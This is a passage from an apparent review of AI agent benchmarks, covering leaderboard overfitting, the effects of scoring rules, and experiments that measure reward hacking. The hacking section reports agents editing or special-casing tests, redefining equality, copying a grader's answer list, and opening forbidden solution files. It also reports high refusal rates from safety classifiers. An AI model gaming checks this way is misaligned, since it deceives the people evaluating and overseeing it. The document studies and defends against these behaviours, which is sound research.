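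The organisers gave the public score twice the weight of the hidden score in the final ranking. The winning team scored 45.5% on the hidden questions and the runner-up scored 54.5%, in both tracks.

Over all runs, agents completed 43% of the public questions and 47% of the hidden ones, which Patel and colleagues take as evidence against overfitting, but the two figures seem to cover different submissions. Judging by the number of runs, the public figure includes every finished submission, even early failures, while the hidden figure covers little more than the selected entries. Those entries averaged about 54% on the public questions, 11 points above the average submission, and only about 4 points of that lead remained on the hidden questions. Some of the drop was due to luck in picking each team's best score, and some was probably due to the hidden questions being harder. Heavy tuning is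 a less likely cause, because most teams reached their best score within their first five finished submissions.

### Programs evolved against a public score

An evolutionary coding agent keeps a collection of programs, asks a language model to alter or combine them, scores the results, and uses the better ones as starting points for the next round. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 100-round runs from four such frameworks. Some of the runs were on ten programming-contest problems from ALE-Bench, where the search had access only to the public score. Afterwards, they took each program that had set a new best public score in its run and scored it on the private tests.

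They counted 30 pairs of a run and a problem:

| Framework | Pairs | Better in public and private | Better in public, worse in private | No change in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A higher public score came with a lower private score in nine pairs and a higher private score in another nine. Pelleriti and colleagues report that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but the counts they give put three above 30%: EvoX, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

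Each loss counts the same, whatever its size. EvoX lost 1, 3 and 45 points on three problems, and the first two losses are trivial on a performance scale where the average human in Imajuku and colleagues' comparison scored 1,260. OpenEvolve lost 1,995 points on one problem.

Problem ahc024 has the most striking contrast. Both systems improved their public scores, but on the private tests OpenEvolve's final program scored 1,606 points above its starting program, while ShinkaEvolve's scored 1,610 points below its own. A program that crashes or runs out of time on some private inputs would produce such a fall, and a starting program with the same fault would leave room for such a gain. Gradual tuning to the public cases seems a less likely cause of changes this large, but the scores alone can't confirm that crashes or timeouts were responsible.

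On ahc027, the private scores of OpenEvolve, EvoX and GEPA got worse and only ShinkaEvolve's improved, by 30 points, so the ahc024 result doesn't show that OpenEvolve generalises better. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the problem predicted overfitting better than the framework did. They report a single result for each framework on each problem, so a second run might well reverse the differences between frameworks on either problem. They recommend publishing a private score next to the public one, which seems right, since all nine losses would have looked like progress from the public score alone.

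### A single entrant

Entrants sometimes publish their scores. Harsh Patel, an independent researcher, entered a 2026 competition to fine-tune a language model on nine kinds of puzzle. Patel's paper, *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), reports a best public score of 0.85 and a private score of 0.86, the latter from a submission that Patel had not selected.

The hidden test had only about 500 problems. Even if one score had used all of them, a model at 0.85 would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and a score on a public subset would be noisier. A one-point difference between submissions is therefore no reason to prefer either, and Patel could hardly have known which to select. The median public leaderboard score among 4,355 teams was also 0.85, so a one-point change could have moved an entrant past many others.

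This record fits the view that scores hold up when the public and hidden problems come from the same source. Here the organisers generated all the problems with the same programs, and Patel could check progress on problems held back from 9,500 labelled training examples instead of relying on the leaderboard. But the record is weak evidence because it covers only one entrant, and an entrant whose score had collapsed might have written a different paper or none at all.

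### Finding the cause of a drop

A competition record can show how closely a ranking on public data matched the ranking on hidden data. It is much worse at showing why, because the entrants chose their own strategies. Teams that added a fallback agent may have been better programmers or tested more carefully, in which case their scores would have held up on hidden data without it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their links between strategy and score are only associations. Isolating the fallback's effect would require adding it to some entries, removing it from others, and rerunning them all on many more questions.

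The feedback experiments did control such things. In both the experiments and the competition records, visible scores were a good guide to hidden-test scores when there were thousands of examples and a reliable grader. This was true for Bertran and colleagues' agents, with either exact scores or one-bit feedback, and for most of Kaggle's human entrants. Both sources also include small samples on which the visible score was a poor guide.

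The two cases differ in what else could have lowered the hidden score. Bertran and colleagues' validation and hidden sets were comparable, but the equipment competition's hidden questions were new versions of the public ones, and some had changed much more than others. For example, one public question asked whether the system supported any forecasting models. Its hidden version asked what types of time-series analysis the system supported, and all 35 runs failed every quality criterion on it.

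With little effort, organisers could score a few untuned agents of their own on both the public and hidden sets to tell whether lower hidden scores come from harder questions or from overfitting. If the untuned agents answer two fewer questions correctly on the hidden set, a tuned entry's score has to drop by clearly more than that to suggest overfitting. Running each agent several times on both sets would show how much of the remaining difference is due to chance.

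The most reassuring competition evidence still comes from human competitors. None of these records covers a large field of autonomous agents, each making hundreds of submissions against a large public set split at random from the hidden one.

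## Re-scoring studies: the same results under different rules

When researchers re-score finished submissions under a new rule, any change in the ranking comes from the rule. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, re-scored submissions from two public leaderboards for agents that speed up real software, GSO with 102 tasks and SWE-fficiency with 498. On both, an agent gets a code repository and submits a patch, a set of edits meant to make the code run faster. The reference solution is an expert's optimisation of the same code. Eight submissions appear on both leaderboards, all using the OpenHands agent harness with different models.

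### Two rules for faster code

GSO counts successes:

score = 100 × (tasks solved at reference speed) / (all tasks)

A patch succeeds if it is correct and at least as fast as the reference (or 95% as fast, according to Epoch AI). Each success is worth 0.98 points. A correct patch that misses the speed threshold earns nothing, no matter how much it sped up the program.

SWE-fficiency gives partial credit. It divides the patch's speedup by the reference's speedup to get a speed ratio, r. A patch with r = 1 matches the reference, and one with r = 0.5 leaves the program taking twice as long as the reference does. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratios over all N tasks, with any ratio below 0.001 raised to 0.001:

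score = N / Σ [1 / max(r, 0.001)]

Each task adds 1/r to the denominator, and a larger denominator means a lower score. A task that matches the reference adds 1. A patch twice as fast as the reference adds 0.5 and one ten times as fast adds 0.1, so beating the reference always lowers the denominator by less than 1 compared with matching it. Falling short can raise it by far more. A ratio of 0.5 adds 2, a ratio of 0.01 adds 100, and a ratio at the floor of 0.001 adds 1,000, which is 999 more than a match.

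If an agent matches the reference on all 498 tasks, the denominator is 498 and the score is 1. If it gets the floor value on one task, the denominator becomes 497 + 1,000 = 1,497 and the score drops to 0.33. Even if the other 497 programs ran infinitely fast, the score would be only 498/1,000, or about 0.50.

The table gives the official results, with ranks in brackets, and a version of SWE-fficiency's score with a higher floor.

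| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency, floor 0.5 | Median speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.18 (1) | 0.1553 (3) | 0.952 (1) | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.45 (2) | 0.1482 (4) | 0.944 (2) | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.47 (3) | 0.2250 (1) | 0.904 (3) | 0.986 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.63 (4) | 0.1024 (7) | 0.888 (4) | 0.993 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.71 (5) | 0.1162 (5) | 0.767 (7) | 0.858 |
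| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.80 (6) | 0.1056 (6) | 0.818 (6) | 0.919 |
| GPT-5 | 6.86 (7) | 0.1571 (2) | 0.867 (5) | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.92 (8) | 0.0313 (8) | 0.613 (8) | 0.497 |

Eight submissions form 28 pairs, and the official GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards rank 9 of those pairs in opposite order. GPT-5 moves the furthest, from seventh on GSO to second on SWE-fficiency. Some reversals are expected by chance, since only one solved task separates second place from third on GSO.

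Chen and colleagues applied GSO's pass rate to the SWE-fficiency patches to see how much of the disagreement came from the scoring rules. The number of conflicting pairs fell from 9 to 6, and the rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.45 to 0.76. The remaining conflicts must come from the tasks and patches.

They also tried the reverse, applying the harmonic mean to the GSO patches that had results available. Agreement got worse, with 11 conflicting pairs and a correlation of 0.24, even though the two benchmarks now shared a rule. This may be because an agent's score under that rule depends mostly on a few severe failures, and there is little reason for those failures to follow the same pattern on two different sets of tasks.

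### How ten tasks can outweigh the rest

Chen and colleagues measured each task's weight as its share of the SWE-fficiency denominator. Depending on the submission, the worst task carries 6.3% to 33.6% of the weight, the worst five carry 31.4% to 73.1%, and the worst ten, which make up 2% of the benchmark, carry 58.5% to 82.8%.

Claude Opus 4.5 is in first place even though one task, with a speed ratio of 0.00134, adds 746 units to its denominator, a third of the total. If it had matched the reference on that task, its score would have been 0.34 instead of 0.225. Dividing 498 by the published scores gives a denominator of about 2,213 units for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3,207 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is in third place. The difference is about 994 units, almost exactly what one task at the floor adds.

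The penalty for a failure also depends on how good the reference is. SWE-fficiency's published results treat an incorrect patch as if the agent had changed nothing, so its speedup is 1 and its speed ratio is 1 divided by the reference's speedup. If the expert doubled the program's speed, the penalty for a failure is one unit. If the expert made it 500 times faster, the penalty is 499 units. As with linear rescaling, the reference solution determines a task's weight, which becomes very large when the expert found a very large speedup.

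Chen and colleagues also tested raising the floor from 0.001 to 0.5. A failure then adds at most one unit, about as much as an agent can subtract by beating the reference. Six of the eight ranks changed, and 8 of the 28 pairs changed order. GPT-5 fell from second to fifth, and Claude Opus 4.6 took first place. Based on the table, the new order conflicts with GSO's on 3 pairs, down from 9.

They don't propose 0.5 as the right value. It has an obvious drawback, because on a task where the reference is 100 times faster than the original program, a patch that makes the program 50 times faster would score the same as one that breaks it. But the test shows that the official order depends heavily on a constant that few readers of the leaderboard will have noticed.

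### Reference solutions that don't hold up

Both rules assume that the reference solution is reliably faster than the original program. Chen and colleagues checked this by rerunning the reference patches for GSO, SWE-fficiency and a third benchmark, SWE-Perf. They used four types of Google Cloud machine with the same memory and number of virtual processors, but with Intel and AMD chips that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. They ran each patch in three rounds on each machine type, for a total of twelve replays.

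They then applied each benchmark's own criterion for accepting a task. GSO requires the reference to run at least 1.2 times as fast as the original on each of a task's tests, or 1.1 times in some cases. SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5%. SWE-fficiency requires the time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the patched program's running time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference faster in all 12 replays | Valid in all 12 replays | Median change in running time |
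|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

Passing all twelve replays is a strict requirement. If the replays were independent, a reference with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all twelve only 54% of the time. So the 63 GSO tasks that failed don't all have bad references. In most of them, the reference was still faster than the original every time.

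SWE-Perf's timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks, but it has the more serious problem that its references barely changed the running time. When a reference is hardly faster than the baseline, a score relative to that reference is mostly noise. SWE-Perf's median in the table is conservative because it counts only statistically supported gains. The benchmark takes its timing tests from the unit tests already in each repository, and Chen and colleagues suspect that these don't exercise the optimised code enough.

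A reference solution can be reliable but still too easy to match to distinguish between strong agents. At least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the reference on 384 of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that stayed valid. No single submission did so on all 384, and taking the best of ten results includes some lucky timings. On the other 66 tasks, the best patch typically reached 85% to 88% of the reference's speedup, but would get no credit under a pass rate that requires matching the reference.

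References can also be plainly wrong. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* takes its reference answers from prize-winning papers in student modelling contests. One task concerns a traditional dance in which people carry a long dragon made of linked benches. The solver must find how fast the dragon's head can move if no handle along the body may exceed 2 metres per second. The paper behind the reference gave 1.406 m/s, but at that speed one handle would move at 2.257 m/s, which breaks the task's constraint.

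The paper calculated speeds only at whole seconds and missed the moment when a handle moves fastest, at 1.605 times the speed of the head. With handles limited to 2 m/s, the correct answer is 2/1.605, or 1.246 m/s. Twelve models had found the right peak and lost marks for it. An automatic check of the limit exposed the error, and the benchmark's builders corrected the reference answer before it reached the leaderboard.

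Experts may also disagree with each other. Another task asks whether momentum is real in tennis matches. Ten of eleven prize-winning papers concluded that it is, but the one the builders had chosen as their only reference concluded that it isn't. The builders now compare each answer with all eleven papers, so an answer that agrees with the majority scores 0.909 and one that agrees with the original reference scores 0.091. They say they exclude such disputed tasks from headline rankings, but their published averages match the individual task scores only if this task is included.

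### Files rejected for their format

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much penalties for malformed output matter. In its benchmark, agents predict the results of laboratory experiments. For example, an agent might have to rank thirteen versions of a chemical reaction by yield. The score is the rank correlation with the measured results, so a perfect ranking gets 1, random rankings average 0, and a perfectly reversed ranking gets −1. A missing or unreadable file also gets −1.

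Thirteen configurations, each combining a model, a harness and a level of reasoning effort, attempted 100 public tasks once each. Of these 1,300 runs, 1,061 counted as valid submissions. Another 94 produced a ranking file that the grader rejected for its format, 130 ended in a safety refusal, and 15 had no usable result for other reasons. The grader gave −1 to 233 of these 239 runs, because a few of the refused runs had already written a valid file.

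The format errors were trivial. In 38 files, the agent had arranged the rankings as an object with named entries where the grader expected a list. In 31, it had used the wrong name for the field containing an ordering, such as "item_ids" instead of "order". Another 20 had the wrong name at the top level of the file, and the remaining five had similar mistakes. The rankings were complete in all 94 files, and a short script recovered them without changing the position of any experiment. The repair used no language model, so it couldn't have improved a prediction.

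The recovered rankings were about as good as those in valid files. They scored 0.032 higher than other configurations did on the same tasks, with a 95% interval from −0.033 to 0.097. An agent's format errors were therefore no evidence that its predictions were bad.

Tu and colleagues calculated the averages under several rules. The first row below covers the 100 public tasks, and the other rows also include 16 private tasks based on unpublished experiments.

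| Refusals | Rejected files | No submission | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | Two GPT-6 Astra configurations lead, and Claude Opus 5.5 (−0.329) and Claude Fable 5.1 (−0.537) are last |
| left out | −1 | −1 | Claude Opus 5 is ninth (0.170) and Doubao is last (−0.065) |
| left out | recovered | −1 | Claude Opus 5 is second and Doubao is seventh |
| left out | recovered | left out | Claude Opus 5.5 (0.486) and Claude Fable 5.1 (0.438) lead |

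Recovering the files raised the averages of Doubao, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and HY4 by 0.14 to 0.38. Doubao, a ByteDance model, averaged −0.126 on the public tasks with the penalty and 0.315 without it, which implies that the grader rejected about a third of its files.

A penalty of −1 is large compared with the differences between models. A rejected file lowers a configuration's score on that task by 1 plus whatever the file would have earned. For a configuration that averages 0.43, six files rejected for misnamed fields in 100 tasks lower the average by about 0.086. That is about the same as the gap between first place (0.478) and sixth (0.393) in the main results.

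A format error is evidence about an agent, since the instructions specified the format and some configurations always followed it. But someone choosing a model to predict experiments could fix the problem with a few lines of code. They would want to know the quality of the predictions and the rate of format errors separately, and they can't recover either from an average that includes the −1s.

### Refusals and missing runs

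Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56% of the public tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69%, in every case because the provider's safety classifier had flagged a biological risk. Both refused every medicine task and most of the biology and chemistry tasks. These two models rank last when each refusal scores −1, but first and second when refusals are left out.

Leaving out refusals makes comparison harder, because the two models then have scores on only 44 and 30 public tasks, mostly in materials science, and those tasks may have been easier. Tu and colleagues tested this with the other eleven configurations, which scored only 0.023 lower on the tasks Claude Opus 5.5 refused than on those it completed, a difference well within the margin of error.

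They also estimated how each configuration would have done on all 100 tasks by fitting a model in which each score is the sum of a task effect and a configuration effect. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first with 0.478, while Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from second to fourth. This adjustment assumes that a model's advantage is the same on every kind of task, which is doubtful for Claude Opus 5.5. It averaged 0.606 on 14 chemistry tasks but 0.185 on four biology tasks, and it completed no medicine tasks.

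A simpler comparison uses only the 28 tasks that all thirteen configurations completed. The same six configurations rank highest, again led by Claude Opus 5.5. But 20 of the 28 tasks are in materials science, and paired tests on the public tasks found no detectable difference between any two of the leading six. The evidence supports dividing the configurations into a leading group and a trailing group, but not naming a winner.

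Runs without a submission are rarer, but leaving them out can bias an average too. Kimi-K3.1-Pro produced no usable file on five public tasks, and the other configurations scored 0.178 higher on those five than on the rest. Kimi therefore missed some of the easier tasks, so its plain average makes it look slightly worse than it was.

Ten of the 15 unusable public runs stopped because the instructions told agents to stop predicting if they accidentally came across the published results. An agent that obeyed and left no ranking scored −1 under the default rule, while a random order would have scored 0 on average. Most agents that stopped still submitted either a provisional ranking or the experiments in the order they had received them. Altogether, 22 runs submitted the original order. The penalty encourages this, because the experiments came in random order and the instructions explained that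 random rankings average 0. But the agents may simply have been trying to complete the required file.

### A penalty that left the order unchanged

*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a penalty for invalid files greatly changed one agent's score but did not change the order of the average scores. Four agents built models for 15 medical prediction tasks, such as estimating which patients would die in intensive care. Each agent attempted every task three times, for a total of 45 runs. An invalid file receives a normalised score of 0, the same as an uninformative prediction.

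| Agent | Invalid runs | Score, invalid = 0 | Score, valid runs only | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 0 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.075 |
| Codex | 0 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.086 |
| AIDE | 0 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.128 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 12 | 0.355 | 0.467 | 0.072 |

AI Scientist v2 produced all 12 invalid submissions, failing to deliver a usable file in about a quarter of its runs. Without the penalty, its score rises from 0.355 to 0.467, and its distance from AIDE shrinks from 0.119 to 0.007. It ranks last either way, but the penalty makes it look much worse than AIDE at building medical models, when the two otherwise look about equally good.

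The choice between averaging scores and averaging ranks mattered more for first place. Autoresearch leads Codex by 0.001 on average score, but Codex has the better average rank across tasks, 1.60 versus 1.80. Neither difference is a good reason to prefer one over the other.

Re-scoring the same submissions on calibration changes the order much more. The main score for most tasks depends only on whether a model ranks high-risk patients above low-risk ones. Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, and lower is better. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them should have the outcome. AI Scientist v2, which is last on the main score, has the lowest calibration error of the four agents. All four do much worse than the simple models that Zhou and colleagues trained for comparison, which had a calibration error of 0.027.

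Some agents submitted patients' ranks instead of probabilities. This doesn't lower a score that depends only on the order of the patients, but ranks are useless as estimates of risk. These runs made up 14% of valid runs and accounted for 75% of the extra calibration error.

Zhou and colleagues then ran the agents again under a new rule. On a task to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, they told the agents that calibration also counted. The average calibration error fell from 0.172 to 0.016, while the score for ordering patients stayed about the same. No agent still submitted ranks as probabilities. This covers only one task, with twelve runs under each rule and large variation between runs, but it shows the limit of re-scoring. Applying the new rule to the old submissions would have suggested that these agents were bad at calibration, when their errors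 were largely due to not being told that it counted.

### What a rank belongs to

All four agents in that comparison used the same model, Qwen3.8 Flash, so the ranking compares their harnesses. Zhou and colleagues also tested different models in the Codex harness. The main score hardly changed, from 0.517 to 0.520 at most, but the calibration error ranged from 0.029 to 0.086. On these tasks, changing the harness affected the main score more than changing the model did.

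Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *When Agents Fail*. They tested each of four models with each of four harnesses on six benchmarks, keeping the tasks, permissions and resource limits the same. The table gives average success rates on 45 software-repair tasks, with four attempts at each.

| Model | With Codex CLI | With OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |
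| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 26.7% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 10.6% | 48.9% |

With Codex CLI, DeepSeek's model ranks first and Kimi last, but with OpenCode, MiniMax ranks first and Kimi second. Gains of 32 and 38 percentage points are too large to attribute to chance. A leaderboard that used only one of these harnesses would misleadingly show one model as clearly the best at repairing software.

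A rank depends on the kind of task as well as on the model and harness. OpenCode is not always the better harness, since MiniMax scored 21.0% with OpenCode and 87.0% with Codex CLI on a benchmark of long planning tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also separated success from what they call valid completion, which means that a run ends normally and produces something the grader can evaluate. An agent that fixes the software and then times out can succeed without a valid completion. With MiniMax on the repair tasks, the DeepAgents harness solved 31.1% (56 of 180 attempts) and Codex CLI solved 30.6% (55 of 180), but ten of the DeepAgents successes came from runs that hadn't ended properly. If only runs that ended properly earn credit, DeepAgents drops to 25.6% and Codex CLI stays at 30.6%, so the order reverses.

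This stricter rule lowered the score in 35 of 72 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, but it didn't change the overall ranking of the four harnesses across the six benchmarks.

Valid completion is also a poor measure of quality. On a set of office tasks spread over several simulated days, Kimi with Codex CLI ended every run properly but scored 12.0 out of 100. With DeepAgents, it ended only 53% of runs properly but scored 58.7.

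*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* is a counterexample. It ran one DeepSeek model in four harnesses, and the model's average score ranged only from 59.81% to 59.88%. The builders conclude that their leaderboard measures the model much more than the harness. That is plausible for tasks that end in a single file of numbers, where the harness has less to do than in a long software repair.

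But their own secondary index casts some doubt on it. This index measures how much of the remaining gap to the human papers an entry closes, relative to the DeepSeek model in its usual harness. Moving that model to Claude Code raised the index from 1.000 to 1.081, the same value as Claude Fable 5.1. The harness may therefore have changed the results on individual tasks in ways that cancelled out in the average.

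The eight submissions on GSO and SWE-fficiency all use the OpenHands harness, which makes the comparison between models cleaner. But the scores measure only how well the models work in OpenHands, and the models could rank differently in another harness.

### When a harsh penalty makes sense

A user may reasonably care most about the worst failures, and Chen and colleagues accept that strong worst-case penalties suit some people. SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean is easier to justify than its odd weights suggest. A speed ratio r is the reference's running time divided by the patched program's, so 1/r is the patched program's running time in multiples of the reference's. If every reference took one second, the harmonic mean's denominator, the sum of 1/r, would be the total seconds needed to run the patched programs one after another. One program at the floor would add more than 15 minutes to a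 job that should take about eight. Someone waiting for the whole job would care more about that program than about all the others.

The harmonic mean gives the right weights only if every reference takes equally long, or if the user runs the programs in proportions that have the same effect. In practice, a program that an expert has made 500 times faster may finish in a few milliseconds, and its owner may not mind if it takes a second.

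A measure of the worst failures also needs enough failures to be stable. When ten tasks determine most of the score, an agent's result may depend on whether it got one difficult patch right. Averaging several runs of each task would help. Publishing the number of failed tasks next to the typical speed on the rest would also help, because readers could then apply their own penalty. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how much each task contributes to the score, which would at least show readers when a few tasks have decided the ranking.

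The −1 for a rejected ranking in *Science Prediction Universe* is harder to defend on these grounds. A perfectly reversed ranking also scores −1, and it would send a laboratory to its least promising experiments first, whereas a file with a misnamed field causes an error as soon as a program tries to read it. Some penalty is still fair, because a laboratory that left an agent running overnight would find nothing usable in the morning, but losing a night is much less harmful than spending weeks on the wrong experiments.

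## Experiments with graders that can be gamed

Re-scoring takes the raw results as given, so it can't be used to separate honest results from hacked ones. Separating them on an ordinary benchmark is slow, because someone has to read what the agent did and decide whether it accomplished the task. Researchers can avoid most of that work by deliberately building a way to game the grader into the test. They then know what a hack looks like and can count how many agents use it.

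Some of these experiments use tasks that no agent can pass honestly, so every pass is a hack. Others use tasks that an agent can pass either honestly or by taking a shortcut.

### How researchers count hacks

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created impossible tasks by taking problems from two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and having a language model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if a function should return 2, the altered test might require 3. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by violating these instructions, so the pass rate is the hacking rate. For SWE-bench, the researchers also confirmed that neither the original correct patch nor an empty one passed the altered tests.

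A pass proves that the agent departed from its instructions, but not that it tried to deceive anyone. An agent that corrects the faulty test and reports the change counts the same as one that hides a special case in its code. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *CHEATBENCH*.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to detect hacks. Agents play text games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi, with access to a small simulated file system. One file contains the solution, and another shows the game's source code, which has a deliberate bug. In two-player games, agents can also find a file with the opponent's prompt and another that lets them add text to what the opponent reads. The program sets a flag when an agent opens the solution, exploits the bug or uses either prompt file.

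The flag reliably shows what the agent did, but not why. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and their game prompts don't forbid it. A weak player might also exploit a bug by mistake. In Tower of Hanoi, the bug lets a player place a larger disk on a smaller one, which is a common error. Gemma-4-31B exploited bugs in 36% of its runs and never used the other hacks. It also had the lowest win rate without hacking, so many of its hacks may have been mistakes.

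*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) detects exploits by applying fixed rules to logs of every command and file access. The tasks involve building data pipelines, investigating faults in service logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged records. Thaman says the basic version of the benchmark contains no planted exploits. Its weaknesses come from common practice, such as keeping grading scripts and metadata where agents can read them. One task is to extract certain identifiers from a 50 MB log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found the grader's precomputed list and copied it in two calls. The answer was correct, but the rules also recorded an exploit.

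Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed hacks. With only 50 unflagged runs checked, however, the rules could still be missing hacks in up to about 6% of unflagged runs. The measured exploit rate averaged 6.5%, so the true rate could be nearly twice as high.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants shortcuts in the data and uses language models as judges. Agents predict a number or a label from 50 columns of synthetic data and try to improve their score on a public test set. The researchers then score the final submission on a held-out set where the shortcut doesn't work.

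In the first task, the rows come in groups, like repeated readings from one device, and each group has its own random offset. About 40% of the variation in the target comes from the columns, 40% from the offset and 20% from noise. The same groups appear in the training and public test data, so an agent can average a group's four training values instead of learning from the columns. This reduces the public error to 0.50 standard deviations, compared with about 0.77 for the best possible model that doesn't exploit the shared groups. The held-out set has only new groups, so the averages don't help there. The second task has near-copies of the public test rows in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no method can predict new ones better than chance.

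Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged all 1,258 runs and agreed on 93.6% of them. On the coin-flip task, however, one judge flagged hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. A third judge, from a model family not being tested, flagged hacking in 59.5% of all runs, close to the first two judges' average of 57.1%.

Judges that agree can still be wrong. Humans labelled 31 runs, mostly difficult ones, and each of the two original judges matched the human label on 19 of the 25 usable cases. Zhong and colleagues could measure missed hacks more directly, because every pass on their tasks is a hack. Judging models caught 86–89% of the hacks on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench ones. A judge could therefore greatly undercount hacks on complicated software tasks.

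The definition of a hack matters at least as much as the judge's accuracy. Prasad and colleagues told the judges to count a submission with clean code as hacking if it showed the expected gap between public and held-out scores. The agents' basic instructions didn't forbid group averages, and included a sample log that listed "try target mean by group" as an ordinary experiment. If a user's future data came from the same devices, averaging each device's past readings would be sensible modelling. Some of these hacks are better described as overfitting to a badly constructed test set.

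Phan and colleagues wanted tasks where cheating is clearer. Each task implies that the agent should do its own work, for example because the task is a job interview. A clue in the files leads to an answer. The researchers define in advance which actions count as cheating, such as reading that answer, but finding the clue doesn't count. A judging model or an automatic classifier labels each run. In one run, Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein for a manager's assessment. After seven of its designs were rejected, it wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next command.

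### Access to tests and feedback

Removing the opportunity to hack works better than almost any other countermeasure. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, agents' hacking rates on the impossible SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero. But agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks, probably because the tests had helped them understand what the code had to do. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing special cases for particular tests or redefining equality so that every comparison came out true.

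Thaman tested a broader set of protections, which the paper calls hardening. They included checking each step, randomising intermediate outputs, protecting the grader's files and limiting what agents could read. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. Agents completed 83.2% of tasks correctly before hardening and 82.8% after, a difference well within the margin of error. Stricter protection of the grader reduced exploits by 41.5% when used alone, and limiting file access alone reduced them by 36.9%.

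These protections didn't hinder honest agents because the hidden files, unlike the tests in SWE-bench, weren't useful for the intended work. The result shows that organisers can close most of the loopholes they know about, but not that agents became less willing to hack. The rules also might not detect a new exploit that agents invented in response.

Feedback after failed attempts had a smaller effect. Zhong and colleagues compared giving agents a single submission with giving them up to ten and telling them which tests had failed. Averaged over all models, the success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, while the hacking rate on tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. But extra submissions also give agents more chances to get a hack working, and the two explanations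 can't be separated using these averages.

Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by asking for human intervention when they found an error in the task. On the contradictory tasks, GPT-5's hacking rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. At least for the OpenAI models, much of the hacking seems to have happened because they had no accepted way to give up. Few leaderboards offer one, since they usually score a missing submission as a failure.

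### Harder tasks

Agents hack more when honest work is harder. Roth and colleagues gave agents fewer guesses in Wordle and more disks in Tower of Hanoi, and hack rates rose for most models and games. Thaman made tasks harder with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, without changing the available exploits. This raised the median length of a successful honest run from 12 to 23 tool calls. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 0% to 1.8%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero (from 13.9% to 22.3%). The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be reliable by itself, but the pattern across models is convincing.

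In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, the rate of hacking fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. They think this is because more data makes it easier to learn a pattern honestly. With 100 rows, the first two tasks have only 20 distinct groups or sets of near-copies, far too few to estimate the effects of 50 columns, so an agent has almost no honest way to get a good score. But on the task with grouped rows, hacking didn't decline as the data grew, so a lack of honest alternatives can't be the whole explanation.

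Earlier hacks also make later ones more likely. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the previous games. Models often took several games to find the solution file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. An agent with a large submission budget and a long memory may behave similarly, so its hacks shouldn't be treated as independent.

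### Instructions and framing

Prasad and colleagues ran half of their trials with a prompt that asked for valid methods and named leakage, duplication and overlap between groups as things to avoid. The prompt reduced the hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 points more often with the prompt, although that could be chance.

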